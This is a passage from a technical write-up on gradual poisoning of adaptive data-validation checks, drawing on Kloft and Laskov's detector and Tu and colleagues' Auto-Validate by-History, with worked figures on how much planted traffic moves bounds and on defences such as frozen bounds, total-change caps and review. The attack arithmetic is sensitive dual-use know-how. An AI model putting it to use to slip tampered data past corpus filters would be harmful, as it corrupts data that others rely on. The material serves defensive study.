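Keeping all the data is safer, but Kloft and Laskov point out that it defeats the purpose of updating, because the detector also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate change. They considered several ways of choosing which record to drop from a fixed window, including the oldest, a random one and the one nearest to the new record, but none stopped the attack.

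A limit on the attacker's share of arriving records makes a much bigger difference. If that share is ε, the expected displacement never exceeds

$$r\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

however long the attack lasts. Good records keep pulling the mean back, and at this distance the two forces balance. With a share of 3%, the mean moves by at most 3.1% of r.

Kloft and Laskov tested the formula on real web requests and attacks from 20 classes. To hide one of these attacks, an attacker had to move the mean by 6% to 18% of r, which by the formula requires controlling 5.5% to 15% of the traffic. For one attack, the formula predicted a minimum of 15.2%. In a simulation of it, the attacker failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

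The formula assumes the detector keeps accepting all good records. But as the mean moves, some good records fall outside the accepted region and no longer pull the mean back. Kloft and Laskov therefore proposed watching the false-alarm rate. If it exceeds a limit, the operator reloads an earlier safe version of the detector and stops updating it. In their tests, 0.5% was a workable limit for a detector that normally raised false alarms on 0.1% of good requests.

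A range check usually refits its width as well as its centre, which lets an attacker push the upper bound higher. In the example slice, with 3% planted documents in every batch, the upper bound can rise from 8,100 words to at most 8,900 if the program refits only the mean and keeps the width at three of the original standard deviations. If it also refits the standard deviation, planted documents at the current bound raise the bound to 12,300 words after one refit and 14,300 after three. The bound then levels off at about 14,500, the greatest length at which a group of this size can pass the mean-based rule.

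Once the attacker holds 10% of each batch, there is no limit to how far the bound can move. At 15%, the distance between the clean mean and the bound, measured on the log scale, eventually grows by about 22% per refit. The gradual attack reaches the same threshold as the sudden one, and filtering before each refit only delays the attack.

### When the unit is a batch

*Auto-Validate by-History* applies range checks to whole batches. For each past run of a data pipeline, the program computes summary figures for a column, such as the number of rows, the mean, the maximum or the share of non-missing values. It then fits bounds to these figures, so one day's data supplies just one value per figure.

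If a figure has mean μ and standard deviation σ over the past K batches, the program can accept anything between μ − d and μ + d. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, the probability of a false alarm is then at most

$$\left(\frac{\sigma}{d}\right)^2.$$

For example, if the share of complete values averages 90% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, bounds of 85% and 95% give false alarms on at most 4% of good batches. For some figures, including means, the program uses a tighter formula based on the normal distribution. It then chooses a combination of checks that catches as many simulated errors as possible without exceeding a set false-alarm rate.

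Tu and colleagues designed the method to catch accidental errors and tested it on 2,000 production pipelines at Microsoft. They assume that all K past batches are good, since engineers usually check the first few runs by hand. This assumption is reasonable for a new pipeline, but less so once the past batches are later ones that nobody has inspected.

An attacker can affect a large share of batches with a very small share of the records. If a bound is computed from seven daily batches, one tampered batch accounts for 14% of the values used. When those values are daily maximums, a single record is enough to tamper with a batch. At 10,000 records a day, that record is 0.0014% of the week's data.

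The daily mean is harder to move. In batches of 10,000 documents like those in the example slice, the mean word count is about 670, with a day-to-day standard deviation of about 9 words. One document of 163,000 words adds 16 words to the mean, which is within three standard deviations. Two such documents add 32 words and trigger an alarm. An attacker who plants 300 documents of 670 words each does not change the mean.

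To handle figures that grow steadily, Tu and colleagues' program checks the change from one batch to the next, instead of the level, if a statistical test indicates a trend. In their traffic example, the table usually grows by 1,000 to 3,000 rows a day. An attacker could use this allowance. Suppose the table has 152,000 rows and real growth is 2,000 a day. The attacker puts 1,000 planted rows in the first day's batch, 2,000 in the second day's and so on, so the total grows by 3,000 a day. After 30 days, the table has 242,000 rows, of which 30,000, or 12%, are planted. Each daily change was within the usual range, but the attacker now controls enough of the batch to defeat a three-standard-deviation rule on its records.

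### Freezing, capping and reviewing

A frozen bound rules out all of these gradual attacks, provided that the data behind it were clean, like the initial datasets in the online-learning experiments. But it rejects more clean documents as the data change, and how many more depends mostly on how tight the bound is. If documents become 5% longer every year, a bound that rejects 10% of clean documents today will reject 15% in five years and 21% in ten. A bound at three standard deviations will go from 0.13% to 0.29% in five years. An engineer can therefore leave a loose bound alone for a long time, but a tight one needs regular updates from newly checked data.

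Capping how much a bound can change at each refit lets it follow slow trends, but the permitted changes compound. A cap of 1% per refit allows a bound to rise 13% in a year of monthly refits and 38-fold in a year of daily ones. The cap should therefore limit the total change over a fixed period rather than the change at each refit.

Even then, comparing each version only with the one before misses slow attacks. TensorFlow's drift alerts have this weakness because they check the difference between consecutive batches, such as two successive days of data, against a threshold set by the user. The 5% weekly increases in the Abilene experiment would pass a weekly cap of 10% indefinitely. A limit on the total distance from a hand-checked bound would stop them. An engineer could, for example, let a bound of 8,100 words rise about 20%, to 9,700, and require a new checked sample before raising it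 further.

The false-alarm limit that Kloft and Laskov proposed does not work against widening. Their accepted region has a fixed size, so moving it towards an attack excludes good records on the other side, which causes false alarms. When planted records widen the range that a check accepts, false alarms become rarer and the check appears to be improving, so engineers have to monitor the bound itself.

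Reviewing every increase in the observed maximum is feasible for a few columns. If clean batches of equal size come from an unchanging source, the second batch contains a new maximum with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on. Ten refits after the first batch should therefore produce about two increases. The attacker who exploits a 10% margin raises the maximum ten times in a row, which is suspicious even if every planted document looks harmless.

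For a large corpus, the number of reviews is again a problem. With the 18,680 bounds assumed for FineWeb2, clean data alone would produce about 38,000 such changes in ten refits. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take more than 300 hours.

Quantile and median bounds are even harder to review, because random variation raises them at about half of all refits. A reviewer would have to ignore small increases, and an attacker can keep each step small. In the example slice, a planted share of 0.5% raises the 90th percentile by 3%, which is not much more than the bound's random error of 2%. Showing the reviewer the last hand-checked bound next to the proposed one would reveal the accumulated change.
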